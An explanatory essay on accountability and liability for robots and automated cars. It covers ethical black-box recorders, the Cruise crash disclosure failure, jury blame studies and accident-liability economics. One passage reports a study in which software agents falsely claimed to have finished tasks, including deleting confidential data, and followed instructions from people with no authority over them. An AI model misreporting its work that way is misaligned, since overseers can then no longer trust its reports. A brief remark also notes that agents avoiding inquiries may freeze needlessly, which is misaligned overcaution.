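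Unlike the robots on a yoghurt line, the robotaxis at a junction may belong to different operators. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report on software agents for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or no central authority exists. They warn that some failures between agents may be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. Red's operator, for example, can question Red but not Blue. A city could change this by granting robotaxi permits only to operators that agree to give it an account of their own robot's approach to the junction after any crash or near miss. The agreement would not cover human drivers, but the police can question them.

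### What an agent would have to be able to do

In most of this work, people or organisations demand accounts, and machines are only what the accounts are about. Cranefield and Oren instead ask what an individual agent would need to give or demand an account itself.

An agent that may have to account for its actions needs to prepare before it acts, for instance by choosing a plan that follows best practice or includes keeping a log. While it acts, it should keep a "trace" that records, for each decision, the relevant state of the world, the options it considered, the one it chose and why, and the results. Afterwards it has to decide what to tell people. Few could make sense of the whole trace, so the agent should start with a summary and then answer "why" questions and "what if" questions, such as whether Red would have stopped if it had trusted its camera less.

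An agent that asks for accounts must also be able to judge whether an inquiry is worthwhile, question the other agent, reach a verdict and choose a remedy. Its standard must be reasonable. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint, even though 20 was possible.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake rescue. A supply robot gives way to a robot rescuing casualties, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The delivery arrives hours late, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks why the robot didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and makes the mapping drones fly more often by postponing their maintenance.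 A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor holds an inquiry, finds that the operator never consulted a technician, and makes doing so compulsory.

The first inquiry found a bad rule, although no robot in the story had done anything wrong. The inquiry also led to a bad remedy, which was discovered only because the operator was accountable to someone too. Cranefield and Oren warn of a slower danger, that each inquiry adds another check until the checks do more harm than the failures.

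They also cite the finding that people become more cautious when they expect to justify themselves, but think well-designed agents could avoid this. Whether agents do depends on what people ask them to explain. If a city demands an account of every crash but never asks about needless waits, a robot that tries to avoid inquiries will freeze at busy junctions. The city should therefore also ask about deadlocks.

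These abilities are a research agenda, not a description of existing robots. The part that engineers have developed furthest is the record.

### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka have argued since 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it "ethical" because they think using robots among people without one would be irresponsible. The box stores what the robot sensed, what it decided and how it moved, with the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour.

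*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard, version 0.1, which is open for comment and not binding. Each black box must hold the robot's name and manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person, so an injured person would at least know whom to ask. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

The draft requires little information about the robot's conduct. The fields for sensors, motors, camera images and decisions are optional. A robot that turns left to avoid something can store a code for the turn and the reason "obstacle detected", but the manufacturer may leave the reason blank. By default, the box would record movement about every two seconds and a camera image about every ten.

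Those intervals may suit a slow indoor robot, but they are far too long for a junction, where a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 20 metres between two movement records. If the clocks in Red's and Blue's recorders disagree by half a second, the error is equivalent to 5 metres of travel at that speed, which is enough to reverse the order in which Red and Blue seem to have arrived.

To reconstruct an encounter, investigators also need to know what each robot expected the other to do, which signals it gave and received, and which priority rule it applied. The draft has fields for commands and replies in words but none for predictions about other agents, though manufacturers can define extra fields. A standard for mixed traffic should require robots to record these predictions. If Red's record shows that it expected Blue to yield, investigators can ask whether Red misread the rule or misjudged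 Blue's speed.

### Evidence from outside the robot

Even a complete recorder captures only what one robot registered. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a fictional case. Rose, who is elderly, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. Its log shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. Rose probably didn't understand the request. The robot's own sensors had also failed, and only an interview with the cleaner explains why. She had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex required. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it worked through the same hub and would have failed too.

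The investigators connect these causes in a "why-because graph", testing each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall, and recommend a backup connection and alerts that go to an engineer instead of Rose. If they had relied on the robot's log alone, they would have missed the disinfectant.

A trial with real equipment gave a similar result. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two accidents staged in February 2024. Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of whom, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton on his arms. In the first accident, Paul and a colleague scuffled and the colleague fell. In the second, Paul had gone back to work without a supervisor when the organisers cut the exoskeleton's power to simulate a failure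 in which a box fell on him. Two investigators who didn't know the script then interviewed everyone and examined the recorder's data.

They were confident about the second accident, because every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell, but they couldn't settle whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, which counted in his favour, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from saving data from his muscle sensors. The scuffle was therefore harder to reconstruct than the machine's failure, even though both people could be questioned.

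The investigators had trouble reading the data and wanted software to replay them. They thought they should have studied the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. Their more confident finding is also open to doubt, because a row of zeros can mean either that the robot lost power or that the recorder broke. Winfield and colleagues now recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal to distinguish the two. One staged day with two investigators can't show how well recorders work in general, but it did reveal faults that a written standard had missed.

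### Recorders in cars

Binding rules already exist for cars. *I can do anything with my AV data* (Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of recorder under United Nations regulations. An event data recorder saves data such as speed and steering from just before and during a crash. It starts when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag, a similar restraint or a device that protects pedestrians deploys. A second recorder, compulsory in cars with automated lane keeping, runs all the time and logs events such as the system switching on, the driver overriding it or the car detecting a collision.

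The first recorder can miss a crash with a pedestrian. If a 1,600 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 30 km/h and carries them along, the impact slows the car by only about 1.3 km/h, so the recorder may save nothing unless an airbag or a pedestrian device is triggered. The second recorder helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the car moved as it did. Neither recorder has to store location, sound or video. The Oxford Robotics Institute has warned that such recorders may lack the right data for investigating collisions and near misses with vulnerable road users.

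Manufacturers often record much more than this. Investigators then depend on the company to hand the data over and to explain them honestly.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after such a crash, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

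If the robotaxi had stored a reason for its last movement, the entry might have read "pulling over after side impact". That would have correctly explained the software's decision but misdescribed the crash. Investigators need images to detect such an error. If the car sped up and slowed down steadily, the dragging lasted about 3.5 seconds, so a recorder that took a picture every ten seconds would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

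Cruise had continuous video, so its failure was in what it told people. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff at those meetings meant to rely on the video to show the dragging and didn't mention it. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, also left out the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to the government and the public.

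| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding the cars unsafe and saying that the company had misrepresented safety information |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, with extra reporting duties for at least two years |
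| 14 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

All three fines were for the account Cruise gave, not for hitting the woman. This fits the answerability view, because authorities could punish Cruise for omitting the dragging without first deciding how much of the harm was the other driver's fault. The omission also made the human driver seem to have caused nearly all of the harm. The dragging was the part that Cruise could prevent from happening again, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

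The case also shows how much accountability depends on people. A robotaxi that could explain more of what it did would not have helped if the company controlled which explanations reached the regulator. A better safeguard would be for the car to automatically send the regulator the complete record of any injury crash before anyone at the company writes a summary.

### When the machine's own account is false

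Software agents that can describe their own work add another source of error. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in which twenty researchers worked with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. These false reports included claims to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

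It was also unclear who should answer for the agents' actions. One person set up each agent, a company supplied its language model, and other people could give it instructions. The agent sometimes followed these instructions even though those people had no authority over it. Shapira and colleagues treat the responsibility of people and institutions for the resulting harm as an open question.

These agents could edit their own memory and instructions, so a robot's account of itself is of little use unless someone can compare it with a record that the robot can't alter. The ethical black box helps because data flows only one way, from the robot into the box. However, the draft standard allows the box to run as software inside the robot's own controller, where it is harder to guarantee that the two are separate. Winfield and colleagues also hope the box will help robots answer the question "Why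 did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that the robot would then have to read its own records, which would break the one-way rule.

### Who may see the records

The data needed to check a robot's account can also reveal private information about people who did nothing wrong. Rose's robot records her movements at home, and Paul's exoskeleton records his muscle activity, which an employer might use to judge how hard he works.

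Pattinson and colleagues surveyed 317 road users in Britain in 2022 and found that support for using data from automated vehicles depends heavily on the purpose. The table shows the share who accepted each use.

| Use of the data | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Accident investigations by insurers | 95% |
| Police inquiries into an incident involving the vehicle | 94% |
| Access for an independent safety body | 87% |
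| Police inquiries into other crimes | 75% |

By contrast, 74% opposed commercial uses such as advertising. Many respondents may not have known what they were agreeing to, since 62% were unaware that such cars could record sound and video inside. The sample was small, and few respondents had used the technology.

Respondents wanted cars to record near misses but didn't support giving all the data to every road user involved. A cyclist nearly hit by a robotaxi would then have to rely on the company or a safety body to investigate. One compromise is to give the cyclist a right to an explanation and an independent body a right to the data behind it.

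Companies may also treat the data as trade secrets. But *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that firms developing private products on public roads, at some risk to the public, owe the public an immediate benefit in return. It proposes that they share vehicle data. This is a good argument for sharing records of crashes and near misses, which concern the people exposed to the risk. It is weaker for data from ordinary trips, which mostly reveal where passengers went.

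### Answers without consequences

An account may change nothing if nobody can act on it. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who distinguishes "soft" accountability, where an institution has to answer questions, from "hard" accountability, where somebody can also impose sanctions or order compensation. Fox found that openness doesn't necessarily lead to either.

Sanctions can also make accounts worse, because people say less when they may be punished for what they admit. Aviation deals with this by keeping safety investigations separate from blame. Winfield and colleagues note that what investigators collect after a major air accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. Robot makers could ask for the same protection, but it should cover only what staff tell safety investigators, not the robot's own records, because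 injured people need evidence for their claims.

Chopra and Singh worry instead that if accountability is only the risk of a penalty, the rule "do not do this" becomes "do not do this, or pay". Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits affected Cruise far more because it took the company's driverless cars off California's roads.

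Regulators can address both worries by making it cheaper for a company to admit a fault than to hide it. Suppose that a suspension would cost a company $50 million, and that regulators discover half of all concealed faults. A company that admits a fault loses $50 million. One that hides it loses an average of $25 million plus half of any fine, so the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make hiding the worse choice. If regulators instead halve the suspension for companies that come forward, admitting the fault also costs $25 million, and any fine would make hiding the worse choice. Regulators can offer this only for faults that a company can fix quickly, because they can't let dangerous cars back on the road just because the company admitted the fault.

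## How people divide blame, and how liability changes behaviour

A jury, judge or regulator still has to divide the blame for a crash even when there is a complete record of it. Some people think the division should match what the public considers fair, because people don't respect a law that seems to blame the wrong party, and because juries bring public judgment into court anyway. Others care more about how a rule makes people and companies behave before the next crash. The two aims can conflict, since a rule that is generous to victims may make potential victims less careful.

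### Different norms for robots

People don't always hold robots to the norms they apply to one another. In 2015, psychologists reported the first direct comparison, based on two online experiments with 316 people. In one dilemma, a runaway train in a mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to make the switch, and blamed it more than the man for doing nothing. They thought the man was allowed to make the switch, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

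A robot that copies human behaviour may therefore be blamed for something people would excuse in a human. But public expectations don't settle what the robot should do. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took nearly the opposite view to the public's, that nobody may trade off one victim against another. Such dilemmas are also rare in traffic, where most crashes result from someone's mistake.

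### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies of cars with two drivers, where one drives while the other watches and can override. A pedestrian dies, either because the second driver overrides a correct decision or because the first makes an error and the second fails to correct it. Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

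Participants blamed the driver who made a mistake, whether human or machine, if only one did, but when both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. The table shows the size of the difference.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short description | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
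| 4. Realistic news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Realistic news article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap in the representative sample is tiny, though its confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 points excludes zero. Real jurors may therefore be much less biased than the first two studies suggest.

The gap arises because people blame a machine less when it has a human partner. In the first study, blame for a machine that drove badly averaged 68 points when a second machine was watching it and 57 when a human was, although it did the same thing in both cases. Awad and colleagues see a similar pattern in the reaction to Uber's test car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, while the press focused on the distracted back-up driver.

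People also seem to expect too much of a human supervisor. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants blamed drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, and that some cited the car's manual as justification. Of the 250 participants, 201 had never or rarely driven such a car, so many may not have known how hard it is to take over in time. This is another example of the moral crumple zone, with the public assigning the blame.

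Awad and colleagues conclude that juries could put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve shared-control cars, and that governments may need to set safety standards instead.

### When the machine drives alone

When a machine has no human partner, people judge it more harshly than a human driver. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers in two studies. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but blamed the automated car more in every case. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues), an experiment with 2,647 people, also found more blame for the automated car when participants had no details of the accident. Blame also depended heavily on participants' beliefs about intentions and about the effort made to prevent the accident.

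In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave more than 900 trial judges descriptions of crashes that were identical except for whether a person or the car itself was driving. Despite their legal training, the judges still assigned more liability to the self-driving car than to the human driver.

People can place this extra blame even on cars that did nothing wrong. When De Freitas and colleagues (2025) described crashes in which another vehicle was at fault, participants held the company behind an automated car more liable than they held a human driver in the same position. The automated car attracted more of their attention, so they thought more about how it could have avoided the crash. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude that manufacturers are right to worry about how juries will decide.

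### Why the findings differ

These results look contradictory, but the studies asked people to compare different things.

| Comparison | Who gets more blame | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine sharing one car, both at fault | The human | Awad and colleagues |
| Automated car and human driver in similar crashes | The automated car | Franklin and colleagues |
| Human and machine acting independently | Whichever broke a norm | Meier and colleagues |

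The last row comes from *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025). In three studies, 628 people read about a human and a machine that acted autonomously in traffic, medicine or war, and that each broke or followed a norm. Participants blamed norm-breakers more than norm-followers, by a similar margin for humans and machines. Neither agent was supervising the other, so participants had no reason to hold the human responsible for the machine's mistakes. Participants also knew how both had behaved, unlike the people who blamed automated cars more after reading about an accident without details. Information about conduct may therefore reduce the bias, though the judges showed it even with that information.

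Studies also seem to disagree about how much people blame the user of a driverless car, because they compare the user with different parties. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, 396 people rated how much they blamed each of five parties after a car hit a pedestrian. When the car was fully automated, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. But in seven experiments with 2,668 people, Zhai and colleagues, in *Not in Control, but Liable*, found that participants held the user of a driverless car more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants didn't think the user had more control, but they expected the user to foresee what might go wrong.

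In their third study, Meier and colleagues also found that the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. People seem to treat blame partly as a fixed total, as Shapley-based formulas do, even though two parties can each be fully to blame. A company can therefore reduce the blame it receives by drawing attention to a human's mistake, even if its robot's mistake was just as bad.

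These findings support deferring to the public on which norms a driver should have followed, because road users rely on those norms every day. There is much less reason to defer when people change their verdict only because the driver was a machine or because a human was sitting beside it.

### From blame to money

A defendant's share of the damages can be larger than its share of the fault. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to the website AI Standard of Care, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, who admitted taking his eyes off the road, and 33% to Tesla. This fits the finding that people blame the human more when both the human and the machine err. The jury awarded $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla was liable for 33% of the compensation,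 about $43 million, and all of the punitive damages, which together came to 74% of the total.

The verdict weakens the worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers, though one case can't show how juries behave in general. Punitive damages let a jury punish a company severely even when it finds someone else mostly at fault.

Jurors may also blame the AI system itself, which can't pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors divide fault before and after the researchers remove the AI from the list of parties. Suppose jurors give an injured pedestrian 45% of the fault, the company 35% and the AI 20%. If they reassign the AI's share to the company, the pedestrian can claim 55% of her loss. If they instead split it between the two in proportion to their existing shares, hers rises to 45/80, or 56%. In many American states, someone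 who bears more than half the fault gets nothing, so she would lose her whole claim. Courts can avoid this by telling jurors from the start to count an AI system's errors as its company's.

### Accidents that two parties can prevent

The economics of accidents gives a reason to look beyond public judgment. Suppose a robot car might hit a human road user, causing the human a loss of 100. The manufacturer can take care by fitting better sensors, and the human by looking twice, at a cost of 3 each. The chance of an accident is 10% if neither takes care, 6% if one does and 2% if both do. The table adds the cost of care to the expected loss.

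| | Human careless | Human careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer careless** | 10 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| **Manufacturer careful** | 3 + 6 = 9 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

It is best for both to take care, because each party's care costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by 4.

Suppose the law makes the manufacturer pay for every accident, and the payment fully covers the human's loss. The human then gains nothing by taking care, so they don't, and they save the 3 it would cost. The manufacturer now expects to pay 10 if it is careless, or 9 if it is careful (3 for care plus 6 for expected accidents), so it takes care and the total cost is 9.

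If the law adds a defence of contributory negligence, a careless human gets no compensation, and so expects to lose 6 if the manufacturer is careful and 10 if it isn't. A careful human pays 3 and gets full compensation after any accident, so the human takes care either way. The manufacturer then expects to pay 3 + 2 = 5 if it is careful and 6 if it isn't, so it takes care too. The total cost falls to 8.

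Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Manufacturer | Human | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer never pays | Careless | Careful | 9 |
| Manufacturer always pays | Careful | Careless | 9 |
| Manufacturer pays unless the human was careless | Careful | Careful | 8 |
| Manufacturer pays only if it was careless | Careful | Careful | 8 |
| Each always bears half | Careless | Careless | 10 |

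The equal split has the worst result, even though it sounds fair, because neither party takes care. Each party's care would still reduce the expected loss by 4, but a party that bears half the loss would save only 2, and care costs 3. A party takes care only if it bears at least 75% of the loss, so no fixed split can make both careful. The shares have to depend on what each party did, which is a reason to prefer blame formulas that take conduct into account.

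Another solution is to charge both parties the full loss. Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, report that the economist Steven Shavell proposed this, in effect a tax on accidents, for a future in which every car drives itself. If each manufacturer has to pay the state 100 when Red and Blue crash, each can save 4 by spending 3 on care. Courts don't have to judge who was careful. The method works less well in mixed traffic, because human drivers would also have to bear the full loss, without compensation or insurance.

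### What biased juries would do to these rules

Using the same numbers, suppose a human will be careless whatever the law, as tired drivers sometimes are, and courts divide the loss only if both parties were careless. A careful manufacturer pays only the 3 for its sensors, while a careless one pays its share of an expected loss of 10. The manufacturer therefore takes care only if its share would be above 30%. The 33% that the Miami jury assigned to Tesla would be just enough, without counting the punitive damages, but 25% would not. A jury with a slight bias towards blaming the human can therefore remove the manufacturer's reason to make the car safer for people who make mistakes.

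If people blame automated cars that were not at fault, and the manufacturer has to pay even when only the human was careless, the defence of contributory negligence has no practical effect. The human then has no financial reason to take care, and the total cost goes back to 9. This liability may also lead companies to put fewer robots on the road, even if those robots are safer than human drivers.

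People might judge accidents differently if they knew what liability was for. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a registered experiment, tests this by telling some participants that liability is meant to encourage investment in safety. Participants judge six traffic accidents that vary in whether a human or a machine was driving, whether the accident was preventable and whether the injured person was at fault. A further condition was run in March 2026.

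### What the result assumes

The claim that full liability makes people careless depends on compensation covering the whole loss, which it rarely does when people get hurt. Suppose the accident also causes the human pain worth 80, which no payment covers. Care then saves the human 4% of 80, or 3.2, which is more than it costs, so the human takes care even if the manufacturer always pays for the rest. Any uncompensated harm above 75 would have the same effect in this example. A pedestrian who risks death is therefore unlikely to step in front of a robot because its manufacturer will pay. Carelessness is more likely when an accident would only dent a bumper, or when drivers are well protected inside their cars.

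The defence also requires courts to know who took care. If the manufacturer is careful, a careless human expects to lose 6 only if the court always detects the carelessness. If the court detects it half the time, the human expects to lose 3, the same as the cost of care, and if the court detects it less often than that, the human has no reason to take care. A robot's recordings could supply the evidence, but the manufacturer usually holds them and benefits if the court finds the human careless, so the injured person needs access to the full record.

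Both parties must also know the rule and respond to it. If a driver's insurance covers everything and claims don't affect the premium, the driver has little financial reason to be careful under any of these rules.

Finally, care by both parties is worthwhile in this example, but better technology could change that. Suppose a careful manufacturer could reduce the chance of an accident to 2% alone, and care by the human as well would reduce it only to 1%. The human's care would then save 1 and cost 3. Ideally, the manufacturer would take care and pay for every accident, and the law would demand nothing extra from the human. How much care to expect from people around robots therefore depends on how well manufacturers can prevent accidents without their help.

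### A model of mixed traffic

Di and colleagues use a larger model to study how the best rule changes as automated cars become more common. A lawmaker first sets the standards of care. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers choose how careful to be. The lawmaker and the manufacturer each anticipate how the others will respond.

When an automated car and a human driver crash, the human's share of the loss is

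*s* = *kA*/(*kA* + *H*)

where *A* is the automated car's level of care, *H* is the human's and *k* is the standard for humans divided by the standard for automated cars. If *k* is 1 and both were equally careful, each bears half. If the car was twice as careful, the human bears two-thirds. The human also bears two-thirds if both were equally careful and *k* is 2.

In simulations with *k* fixed at 1, the manufacturer makes its automated cars more careful as their share of traffic rises to about 70%, while human drivers become less careful around them. Human drivers also take less care around automated cars than around other human drivers. Economists call this reduced care moral hazard. It reduces the benefit of automated cars, but the total crash rate still falls as they become more common.

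If the manufacturer cares mainly about saving money on sensors, its cars drive less carefully than humans, and the crash rate rises as their share of traffic grows to about 40%. Separate lanes for automated cars also raise the crash rate while those cars are less than about 60% of the total, because the manufacturer no longer has to pay for crashes with human drivers and so buys cheaper sensors.

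The lawmaker's best choice of *k* falls as automated cars spread. It is above 1 while they are a minority, which means a stricter standard for humans, and below 1 once they are more than half of traffic. The best rule reduces the total cost to society only slightly compared with treating human drivers and the manufacturer alike. While automated cars are a minority, it produces slightly more crashes, because the lawmaker also counts the cost of taking care. A badly chosen rule does more damage. With *k* at 0.2, the law is so strict with the manufacturer that human drivers take hardly any care.

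These results are useful for the direction of the effects but not their size. Di and colleagues chose the parameters partly so that the model would have a single equilibrium. They also tried to match human crash rates to a study that recorded 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, but gave the rate as 0.08 instead of 0.008. The model may therefore greatly overstate how dangerous human drivers are, and so overstate the value of automated cars.

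The model also assumes a single manufacturer, so when two automated cars crash, the same company pays for both and the division of blame between them has no effect. If robots from different companies met at a junction, each company would have a reason to leave the other to take care. The model further assumes that drivers always know when they are facing an automated car. If they couldn't tell, they would have to take the same care around every car, so any carelessness would also put other people at risk.

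Earlier models showed a similar risk. Di and colleagues describe one by Chatterjee and Davis (2013) in which human drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as automated cars become more common, which cancels part of the reduction in rear-end crashes.

### What drivers actually do

There is much more theory than evidence about real behaviour. In the online driving experiment, drivers with automatic steering stopped taking turns, but they were responding to a lower risk of crashing, not to a liability rule.

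Awad and colleagues warn that drivers may learn not to correct a machine's mistake if leaving it uncorrected makes the machine more likely to get the blame. Their ratings suggest that this incentive is small. In the first study, a human who wrongly overrode the machine got about 85 points of blame, and one who failed to correct its mistake got about 76. If a supervisor thinks the machine is wrong with probability *p*, and the wrong choice will kill a pedestrian, the expected blame is 85(1 − *p*) for overriding and 76*p* for doing nothing. Someone who wanted only to avoid blame would override when *p* was above about 53%, compared with 50% for someone who wanted only to save the pedestrian.
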